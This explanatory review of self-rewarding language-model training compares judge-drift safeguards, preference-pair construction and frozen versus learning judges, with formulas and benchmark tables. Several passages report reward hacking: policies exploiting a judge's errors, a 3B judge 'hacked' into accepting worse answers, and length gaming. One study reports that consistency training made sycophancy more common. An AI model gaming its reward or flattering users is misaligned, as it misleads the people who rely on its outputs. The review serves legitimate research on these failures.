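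CREAM can respond when the judge's bias changes between rounds. If the length bonus doubles to 0.4, the order of some pairs flips, $C$ falls and the loss becomes more conservative. CREAM therefore protects against abrupt judge drift, but less against slow drift, which flips only a few pairs per round. If the judge's bias stays the same, CREAM's only protection against overoptimisation is its general restraint on margins. A fall in $C$ does not show whether the judge is getting worse or improving, because a new model that corrects its predecessor's mistakes also disagrees with it.

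Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that successive models share many errors. On Llama-3, $C$ between the models after rounds 1 and 2 was 0.92 with CREAM and 0.46 in the unprotected loop. CREAM ranked pairs with known labels more accurately than the other self-rewarding methods, but its accuracy was at most 70%. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of pairs. If CREAM's 92% agreement and 70% accuracy held for the same pairs, the two models would agree on the wrong order for at least 22% of them, since 30% would be in the wrong order and the models would disagree on only 8%. The best margin for labels that are right 70% of the time is 0.85, but a $C$ of 0.92 sets the margin at 2.44.

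Part of the rise in agreement follows from the method, because smoothing keeps the model from changing much in a round, and a model that didn't change at all would rank answers exactly as its predecessor did. The figure for the unprotected loop is also doubtful. A $C$ of 0.46 corresponds to a tau of −0.08, but Wang and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.50, which is another measure of how alike two rankings are. For rankings of five answers, if the average tau is −0.08, the average Spearman correlation can be at most 0.15, so the two figures can't describe the same rankings.

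The most direct test of the objection is to compare the current model with a judge that doesn't share its history. Wang and colleagues did this for the first round, using the external reward model to compute $C$ while the current model still chose the labels.

| Average accuracy after one round | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 49.35% | 80.24% |
| Previous model sets $C$ | 48.83% | 81.72% |
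| External reward model sets $C$ | 50.16% | 81.58% |
| External reward model chooses the labels | 58.86% | 83.09% |

The two ways of setting $C$ worked equally well for Llama-3, but for Llama-2 the external comparison was 1.3 points better and turned a small loss into a small gain. So the objection has some merit for the weaker model, which is also the one that needs protecting. But shared errors have little time to build up in a single round, so the test can't show what happens after five rounds.

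The last row matters more in practice. For Llama-2, having the external model set the level of confidence added 1.3 points, while having it choose the labels added 10. Estimating how unreliable the loop's labels are doesn't identify which ones to reverse, so a good outside judge, if available, is better used to label the pairs.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined the objection more broadly. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four known faults, and then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. CREAM was not among the seven, but one was a simplified form of self-rewarding training, in which the model scores its own answer from 0 to 5 and then trains on the score followed by the answer.

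Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task, usually became less common. Sycophancy, tested by whether the model agreed with a user's wrong greatest common divisor for two numbers, usually became more common, and no method reduced it in more than 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that making a model consistent removes a fault that comes and goes with the wording of the prompt, and strengthens one that the model shows every time. However, their ablations showed that fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the drop in the first kind of fault.

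They also prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if answers with higher scores are more likely to have it. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and 40% of those are sycophantic, while only 10% of the low-scoring half are. An answer picked at random is sycophantic 25% of the time. The best-scoring of four is sycophantic 38% of the time, because at least one of the four nearly always has a high score. Two rounds of a judge with this preference would agree closely, so $C$ would be high even as sycophancy increased.

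### Agreement between two signals in the same round

Even without an earlier version for comparison, a self-rewarding model provides two judgments of a preference pair, the verdict it writes when prompted and the DPO reward implied by its probabilities. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two during ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B. They disagreed on 49.5% of new preference pairs in the first iteration and 52.5% in the third.

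That is about what coin-flipping would produce with two answers to choose from. One of the two judges, this model's written verdicts, was close to guessing, with about 50% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge on half of all pairs. The high rate of disagreement is therefore mainly evidence that the written judgments were useless at this scale, which fits Wang and colleagues' decision to avoid them.

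Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), uses agreement between two judges in two ways. It includes a pair in DPO only if both judges prefer the same answer at that point in training, which filters out doubtful labels. It also adds a consistency loss that trains the judges to agree. To reduce position bias, SCIR averages the written judgment over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

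Let $P$ be the probability that the implicit reward gives to answer 1 being better, and $Q$ the probability from the written judgment. When the implicit reward is more than 70% sure of either answer, the consistency loss treats $P$ as fixed and trains $Q$ on the KL divergence between the two judges plus the entropy of $Q$, a measure of its uncertainty. The two terms add up to

$$-Q\log P-(1-Q)\log(1-P).$$

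The loss does the same with the roles exchanged when the written judgment is more than 70% sure. Zhou and colleagues added the entropy to stop the judges from agreeing by both answering 50–50. But if $P$ is 0.75, the expression is 0.56 at $Q=0.75$ and falls to 0.29 at $Q=1$, so the loss trains the written judgment towards complete certainty rather than a matching 75%. The written judgment can then push the implicit reward the same way. In CREAM, by contrast, agreement on 75% of pairs gives a target of 75%.

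The results on AlpacaEval 2 are nevertheless much better than those of the ordinary loop.

| Model and source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate at the start | After three rounds | Answer length after three rounds, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, written judgments | 10.65% | 10.74% | 1,192 |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.66% | 14.15% | 1,390 |
| Mistral-7B, external reward model | 10.18% | 15.91% | 1,291 |
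| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.81% | 24.92% | 1,941 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, written judgments | 23.52% | 24.01% | 2,871 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.06% | 35.02% | 2,161 |

Agreement may not fully explain SCIR's surprising lead over the external reward model. SCIR also relabels its pairs throughout training, while the other methods label them once per round. It penalises length too, starting in the second round for Mistral-7B-Instruct and the third for Mistral-7B.

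Zhou and colleagues tested each component's contribution by repeating the last round on Mistral-7B with one component removed at a time. The full method raised the win rate from 18.49% to 24.92%. The win rate reached 22.69% without the consistency loss, 22.43% without the filtered and continually updated labels, and 23.44% without the length penalty. Removing any one component lowered the result by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so none accounted for most of the gain. The starting model had already been through two rounds of the full method, so the ablation may understate each component's contribution.

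SCIR barely changed accuracy on tests with fixed answers. GSM8K accuracy went from 36.62% to 36.47% on Mistral-7B and from 49.20% to 48.92% on the Instruct model, and MMLU hardly moved. The training prompts had little to do with either test. But this means that all the reported improvement in answers was measured using GPT-4 models as graders. On the Instruct model, that improvement had almost stopped by the last round, when the score rose from 34.83% to 35.02%.

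The shared-bias objection applies more strongly to SCIR than to CREAM, because SCIR trains for agreement directly. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on agents that assess their own beliefs, gives a worked example in which 44 of the 101 conclusions that a self-assessment rejected were ill-founded, compared with 1 of the 39 it approved. The assessment is useful because it sometimes contradicts the conclusion, and rewarding agreement pushes it towards adding no information beyond the conclusion itself.

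SCIR's filter removes preference pairs on which its two judges disagree. Zhou and colleagues report that agreement between the judges rose with each round, so the filter removes fewer pairs each time, whether or not the labels have improved.

Results on RewardBench, whose labels come from outside the loop, are evidence that the preference labels improved. With both SCIR and the ordinary loop, the verdicts on which the two judges agreed were more accurate than either judge's verdicts alone. Over three rounds, the accuracy of these agreed verdicts on the Instruct model rose with SCIR and fell without it. However, RewardBench doesn't contain the policy's own new answers, where a bias shared by the judges would do harm.

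Longer runs with other agreement rewards give reason for caution. One popular method has a model solve a problem many times and rewards the solutions that reach the majority answer. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this can help on small sets of problems. It also describes a study in which every self-generated reward eventually collapsed on larger sets, by about 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. These runs used reasoning tasks and a different training method from SCIR, so their step counts don't transfer to it.

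### Past verdicts as a memory

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels by combining agreement within a round with agreement across rounds. The judge compares the same two answers eight times and writes a critique each time. A vote for answer 1 counts as −1 and a vote for answer 2 as +1. The method averages the eight votes, adds the average of the labels it gave this pair in earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the total as the new label. If the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the label favours answer 2, although a narrow majority of the current votes went to answer 1. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the others −1. If the total is zero, the pair has no effect.

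A critique also receives a bonus of 0.1 if it matches the label and closely resembles the judge's other critiques of the same pair. The table shows average accuracy on five judging benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Training labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Current majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Current votes plus memory | 70.3% | 72.2% |
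| Current votes plus memory, with the critique bonus | 71.0% | 73.5% |

Memory scored 0.8 and 0.5 points higher than a plain majority vote, and the full method beat training on human labels by about 1 point. Liang and colleagues also report less position bias. The differences are small, but the benchmarks have outside labels, so the judge can't raise its score on them just by agreeing with itself.

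A long memory of past labels limits drift more than CREAM's comparison with a single earlier model. If every past label for a pair favours answer 2, all of the current judge's votes must favour answer 1 just to cancel them. But the memory also preserves any bias the judge had at the start, since the first labels come from the untrained model. ConsistRM trains only the judge, on a fixed set of answers. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy would write new answers each round, and the memory would have no past labels for them.

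## Building preference pairs from earlier models or human answers

In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, the current model writes both answers in every preference pair. As it improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and a pair can end up providing little training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, over four rounds of standard self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1-8B. The gap between the scores that an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The paired answers also became more alike in the model's internal representations. They propose taking the two answers from different versions of the model.

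### Why similar answers teach little

Training changes the model's weights in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, as before. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 in every round and shrinks as the margin grows. The bracket gives the direction, which is to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. If the answers are nearly the same, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel.

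Suppose two 100-token answers share their first 90 tokens. DPO sums over tokens, so the terms for the shared tokens cancel and the pair trains the model only on the last ten. If the answers are identical, the loss stays at 0.69 for any policy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove a more general version, where the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. The constant depends on the model and the pair, so it could grow between rounds and offset the smaller distance. In their experiment, the signal had weakened by the fourth round, but the standard loop was still improving, with its length-controlled win rate rising from 17.54% to 19.92%.

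The gradient argument also doesn't cover pairs of answers that are equally good but share almost no words. For these pairs, the bracketed term is large, and training pushes the model strongly in a direction unrelated to quality.

### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from a provisional model

The researchers first trained an initial model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples and 1,871 judging examples. GPT-4o supplied the judgments, which the researchers filtered against the data set's own ratings, as in the original self-rewarding loop. Each round then has six steps:

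1. The current model writes seven answers to each prompt, and the initial model writes seven more.
2. The current model grades all 14 on the five-point rubric of Yuan and colleagues.
3. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a provisional next model.
5. The provisional model writes seven answers to each prompt, and the current model grades them. If the best of these outscores the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. The rejected answer stays the same.
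6. The researchers discard the provisional model, go back to the current one and train it with DPO on the upgraded pairs.

In step 3, which the paper calls "anchored rejection", the rejected answer comes from the initial model only if that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise it comes from the current model, so the rejected answer isn't always anchored to the initial model. In the first round the two models are the same, so step 3 picks the worst of 14 samples instead of seven.

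Each round of the method needs two DPO runs, one for the provisional model and one for the real one. The researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the standard loop, so that each used four DPO runs. The amount of writing and grading still differed. The method uses 21 answers per prompt in each round, or 42 over two rounds, while the standard loop uses seven per round, or 28 over four. However, the standard loop trained on twice as many prompts.

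### Results at equal training cost

The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B, graded by GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. The third row is an ablation that keeps the initial model's answers but drops the provisional model, so each round has only one DPO run.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.73% | 5.96% | 6.3% | 4.81 |
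| Standard self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.92% | 19.69% | 8.8% | 5.66 |
| Initial model's answers only, four rounds | 25.73% | 29.06% | 13.4% | 5.88 |
| Full method, two rounds | 27.94% | 29.44% | 14.6% | 5.89 |

The full method beats the standard loop by 8 points on the length-controlled rate, and their confidence intervals on Arena-Hard don't overlap. But the advantage varies a lot between models.

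| Model | Length-controlled win rate, standard | Length-controlled win rate, full method | Arena-Hard, standard | Arena-Hard, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.37% | 3.41% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 35.57% | 38.70% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.53% | 34.01% | 21.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.48% | 30.58% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

The improvement is large for Qwen and small for the largest Llama. The researchers also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama on questions with fixed answers, where GPT-4o's preferences can't affect the scores. GSM8K accuracy was 53.0% at the start, 55.0% after standard training and 56.3% after training with their method. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the figures were 50.5%, 51.8% and 54.4%. These gains are modest, but the method also scored higher on ARC and on a programming test. An extension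 to online reinforcement learning also helped on mathematics problems, according to the ICML 2026 abstract of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

Most of the benefit comes from using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones, which raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.8 points. Adding the provisional model raised it by another 2.2. On the raw win rate, the two steps added 9.4 and 0.4 points. The timing of the gains also fits the diagnosis. With the first step alone, the lead over the standard loop grew from 1.1 points after the first round, when there was no older model to draw on, to 7.2 after the third. But the researchers didn't test the provisional model without the initial model's answers, so its separate effect is unknown.

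This result seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. The two findings are compatible if the standard loop's pairs had too little contrast. In that case, worse rejected answers would help at first, and the benefit would level off as the gap between the initial and current models grew, but two to four rounds are too few to show whether this happens.

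Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested a similar contrast without a judge. They trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same developer, on 50,000 prompts. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. So training on pairs that include a weaker model's answers can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than what it already writes, although the gain from this single round was small.

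### Human answers as the chosen side

An older method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), instead keeps the chosen answer fixed. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in the same month as the original self-rewarding paper. SPIN starts from a data set of prompts with good answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and each pair uses the data set's answer as the chosen one and the model's as the rejected one. The loss is the same as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference.

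SPIN has no judge, so judge drift can't occur. In one example, the prompt was about how people in Southampton commute, and the model's answer gave precise percentages that were probably made up. The data set's answer included a disclaimer about lacking current data and listed buses as the usual choice. After a round of training on such pairs of answers, the model gave a similar answer without the percentages.

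Chen, Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for four rounds with 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six tests with fixed answers rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point combined. The paper describes the data as human-annotated, but OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues, so the experiment shows a model catching up with a stronger model's answers rather than human ones.

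The shrinking gains follow from the loss. Suppose the model's answers come to have exactly the same distribution as the data set's. For any policy that training might move to, the average margin $m$ over all pairs is then zero, because both sides of each pair come from the same distribution. The function $-\log\sigma(m)$ is convex, so its average can't be lower than its value at the average margin:

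$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(m)]\;\ge\;-\log\sigma(\mathbb{E}[m])=\log 2\approx0.69.$$

When the model's distribution matches that of its training data, leaving the model unchanged gives a loss of 0.69, and no update can lower it. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that with a suitable $\beta$, training keeps changing the model as long as the two distributions differ. Training therefore has a known end point, which guards against drift, but they acknowledge that the model can't go beyond its data.

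A self-rewarding loop has no such ceiling, since its chosen answers can improve. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that SPIN's length-controlled win rate was below the initial model's 8.73% after each of the first three rounds and only 8.93% after the fourth. They attribute this to SPIN's fixed chosen answers. But they developed a rival method, and GPT-4o graded the test, so the result doesn't contradict SPIN's gains on questions with fixed answers.

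### Adding the initial model's answers to SPIN

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, combined the two kinds of anchor to keep SPIN from running out of signal. Their method, T-SPIN, trains on three answers to each prompt: the data set's answer $y$, the current model's answer $y'$ and the initial model's answer $y_0$. With their default settings, the loss on one prompt is

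$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)-0.1\,\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y')-\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big).$$

The first term has less effect as $y'$ approaches $y$, but the second remains effective because $y_0$ never changes. T-SPIN also drops the reference model from the loss. The table gives average scores over ten tests for a 7-billion-parameter model whose starting average was 38.56.

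| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the second term | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaked in round 3 and then slipped, while T-SPIN was still improving in round 5. Using the initial model's answers added 3.1 points in round 2, but the gain later shrank to 1.7. The late decline disappeared even without those answers, so dropping the reference model explains at least part of the stability.

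T-SPIN's second term assumes that the current model writes better answers than the initial one, but the method doesn't check this. If a round of training made the model worse, the term would still favour its answers. The first term, which uses the data set's answers, limits the damage because it has ten times the weight. A self-rewarding loop that ranked its answers by age alone would lack this correction.

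### What fixing the answers leaves open

In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the current model still judges old answers against new ones, with whatever biases it has at that point. A frozen judge would at least keep those biases constant. Holding some of the answers fixed can even give a bias more influence. The judge in the earlier examples adds 0.2 points for every 100 words, so two 400-word answers of quality 3.8 both score 4.6, and the standard loop drops the pair as a tie. If one of them is replaced by a 200-word answer of the same quality from the initial model, that answer scores 4.2. The pair now counts as valid, and training on it only teaches the model to write longer answers.

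DPO can exaggerate such a contrast far beyond the data. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The model went from writing about 6 headings per answer to writing 81, making nearly every word a heading. When both answers in the training pairs had three headings, the number the model wrote hardly changed.

Some of Wang, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that length had this kind of effect. For Mistral-7B, the second round raised the raw win rate from 32.05% to 35.16% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 32.11% to 30.58%. The two rates also moved in opposite directions for Llama 3.2-3B. They diverged most when Auto-J 13B, a separate judge model, graded the answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The raw rate then rose from 31.30% to 35.40%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to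 19.87%.

The provisional model adds to the risk of overoptimisation because it has just been trained on the judge's preferences, and the same judge then picks the best of the provisional and current models' answers. If the judge overrates some habit, this second selection is likely to favour more extreme examples of it.

A wide gap between chosen and rejected answers is poor evidence of progress, because the gap also grows when the rejected answers get worse. Suppose the best answer scores 4.6, and adding the initial model's answers to the pool lowers the worst score from 4.2 to 3.0. The gap grows from 0.4 to 1.6, though the chosen answer is no better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini measure the gap, which avoids relying on the loop's own scores, but the gap can still grow for the same reason.

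The margin inside the loss can mislead in a similar way. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −120 to −110 and lowers the rejected answer's from −100 to −105. The margin has improved by 15, but the model is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Wang, Sun and colleagues found this mismatch in nearly half of the samples in one round of SPIN, so they removed the reference model.

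Wang, Wang and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy in any round. They also didn't combine their method with training for the judge, such as meta-judging, and they say the method would stop working if self-rewarding training failed to improve the model at all. A partial check on the judge would take almost no extra work. Each round's judge already grades seven answers per prompt from the same initial model, so a rise in those answers' average score would mean the judge had become more generous. Wu and colleagues detected their own judge's growing leniency this way.

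## Frozen judges compared with judges that keep learning

Developers can prevent judge drift by freezing the judge's weights. But the policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors, and it can improve until the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. A judge that trains alongside the policy might keep up, but its errors can also grow. Results published in 2026 seem to conflict. One system improved for six rounds with a frozen judge, while in another, the frozen judge fell behind a learning one after three rounds.

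### How a frozen judge reaches a ceiling

The limit follows from how a policy learns from scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Tencent, derives it for two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to the same prompt, which the judge scores $E(y_i)$ and $E(y_j)$. If training moves a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from $y_j$ to $y_i$, the policy's average score changes by

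$$\varepsilon\,\big[E(y_i)-E(y_j)\big].$$

Only differences between the judge's scores affect how the policy is trained. If the judge gives two answers the same score of 0.9, the policy gets no extra reward for writing the better one more often.

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt often become closer in quality. If they all satisfy every criterion the judge applies, they all get the same score, so the policy's progress causes a loss of signal.

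In practice the training signal may turn into noise instead of disappearing. Most of the systems in this section train with GRPO, which usually divides the difference between an answer's reward $r_i$ and its group's average $\bar r$ by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Each $A_i$ is −1 or +1 whether four answers score 0.2 and four score 0.8, or four score 0.90 and four score 0.91. If the 0.01 difference in the second case is due to chance, the policy trains on it as strongly as it would on a real difference of 0.6. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the policy.

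The ceiling therefore depends on both the judge and the tasks. A judge that gives every answer full marks on an easy task may still give the same policy's answers different scores on a harder one.

### A frozen judge with source documents

SCOPE gives three roles to copies of one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task based on it, such as a long-form question or a plan. A solver, which is the policy, searches Wikipedia and writes an answer. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the challenger's source material, writes yes-or-no criteria and scores each answer by the share of criteria it meets.

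The challenger and solver train in turn, for 20 steps each per round. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half of the criteria on average, and the solver trains only on tasks where its average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. A weak KL penalty discourages both roles from diverging from the same starting model in every round, whereas DICE updates its reference model each round.

The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by GPT-5.4-mini. In the last column, the policy trained on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections. Stronger models supplied the criteria, but the grader was the same frozen model.

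| Starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The solvers also improved by 8 to 14 points on seven sets of short factual questions, although they had trained only on open-ended tasks. The factual questions have reference answers, so a persuasive style is less likely to explain the gain. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the search format.

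Kwan and colleagues continued the Qwen3-8B run for three more rounds, and the average rose to 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8. The run was still improving after six rounds, but the gain per round had shrunk from about 2 points to 0.4.

Their argument for why a frozen judge suffices rests on what the judge can read and the solver can't. Let $q$ be the task, $d$ the document and $\mathcal G$ the list of criteria. The argument requires that

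$$H(\mathcal G\mid q,d)<H(\mathcal G\mid q),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. The inequality means that the document reveals something about the criteria that the task alone does not.

Suppose the task is to explain how a town rebuilt after a flood, and the article gives the year, the cost and the engineer's name. The judge can turn these facts into criteria and check an answer against them, even if it could not have answered from memory. Its advantage over the solver comes from the article, so it keeps that advantage when the solver becomes the better writer.

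The solver can still learn to meet the criteria on one kind of task, and then the signal fades. To test this, Kwan and colleagues froze the challenger after the first round. Over the next two rounds the solver gained 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 when the challenger kept learning. The solver's average score from the judge rose to 0.71 with the frozen challenger and stayed near 0.5 with the learning one. The judge was the same in both runs, so harder tasks were enough to restore the signal.

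They also varied the size of the judge during a single round, changing either the model that graded answers or the model that wrote the criteria. Varying the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the final average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, because it often left out facts from the document, so any answer on the right topic could pass. A 32-billion-parameter writer raised the average by just 0.5 points. One round is too short to tell whether a stronger judge would raise the level at which a long run settles.

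Documents did not protect the judge from overoptimisation. The full system reduces the reward for answers longer than 1,024 tokens, down to 5% at 2,048. Without this penalty, the solver shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and the average score fell from 37.7 at the start to 32.8 in round 3. The system also rejects tasks that don't relate to the source document. Without that check, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and the average fell to 37.4. Both runs had kept pace with the full system for two rounds, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the decline.

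### Checking a frozen judge during training

SCOPE's results show whether the policy improved, but they don't directly measure the judge's errors on the policy's new answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured these errors in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* by training on mathematics problems with known answers and recording whether each of the policy's answers was correct. As in Zhou's experiment, the reward did not depend on the known answers.

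Their judge is a model of about 27 billion parameters built by their employer, FuturixAI. It reads a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They run it with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results to reduce position bias. They then adjust the probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and freeze both the judge and the formula. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B.

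A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. The *expected calibration error* measures the mismatch. It sorts the scores into ten ranges of equal width and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|c_b-s_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in range $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $c_b$ is the share that are correct and $s_b$ is their average score. Suppose half of all answers score 0.9 on average and 80% of them are right, while the other half score 0.3 and 30% of them are right. The error is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0=0.05$.

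Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074. A second judge, which took its verdict from the same underlying model's next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. Both judges were frozen and calibrated on the same labels, so the comparison supports the first judge's way of reading a verdict from the model but doesn't show whether a judge should keep learning.

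The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps of the run. A constant shortfall does little harm, since GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. Overoptimisation would have pushed the score above the accuracy, and this didn't happen.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
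| Next-word probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key. Its lead over the other judge could be due to chance, because Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each setting only once.

A frozen judge can be well calibrated on some problems and less so on others. When the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, while 17% of the answers were right. The judge had gone from slightly too strict to too lenient, though its weights had not changed. Its calibration error rose to 0.11, and the policy's accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key. The share of wrong answers that the judge passed stayed at 9–10%, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest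 refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which would be a very small update to the judge.

Calibration error is also a poor measure by itself. If 30% of a policy's answers are right, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 has a calibration error of zero but gives the policy nothing to learn from. To be useful, a judge has to score right answers above wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the calibrated judge scored the right one higher 95.6% of the time, and the other judge did so 94.3% of the time.

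Frozen judges have done much worse elsewhere. In Wang's experiment on judge hacking, a fixed 3-billion-parameter judge accepted more and more of a policy's answers while the accuracy of those answers fell. In the CREAM experiments, a Llama-3 policy lost accuracy in its second round even though a fixed external reward model chose its labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is about 15 times as large as the policy it trained, which probably made it harder to fool, but the judge in a self-rewarding loop has no such size advantage.

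### Where a learning judge pulled ahead

*J-Zero* contains the most direct comparison of a frozen judge with a learning one. It also has a challenger that writes harder and harder tasks and a solver that answers them. In the main comparison, the challenger and solver both start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training. The judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads a task and an answer, without a source document or written criteria, and outputs a single number.

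J-Zero is therefore not strictly self-rewarding training. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge's developers had trained it on 26 million preference pairs, so it brought a lot of outside information into the loop.

The judge trains for eight steps at the end of each round, on equal numbers of two kinds of preference pair:

- The solver's answer to a task is the chosen one and the challenger's answer to the same task is the rejected one, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks well.
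- An answer assembled from the solver's work on three to five subtasks is the chosen one and the solver's direct answer is the rejected one, because the subtasks should be easier to get right.

These labels depend on how the system produced the answers and never on the judge's scores, so a judge that overrates some habit can't label its own training pairs in favour of it. The pairs could still favour the habit if, for example, the habit is writing long answers and the assembled answers tend to be longer.

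The table gives average scores for 11 benchmarks with checkable answers or instructions, mostly mathematics, and for three open-ended ones: AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and a creative writing test.

| | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained on solver–challenger pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
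| Judge trained on subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The two main runs stayed close for three rounds. Then the run with the frozen judge levelled off, while the run whose judge kept learning improved through round 10. The run with the learning judge finished 1.66 points ahead on the checkable benchmarks and 4.44 points ahead on the open-ended ones. The run with the frozen judge still achieved about 82% of the other run's improvement on the checkable benchmarks and 60% on the open-ended ones.

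The researchers stopped each run when its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and reported the best version from before that point. The results therefore don't show how far a policy would have declined with further training against the frozen judge.

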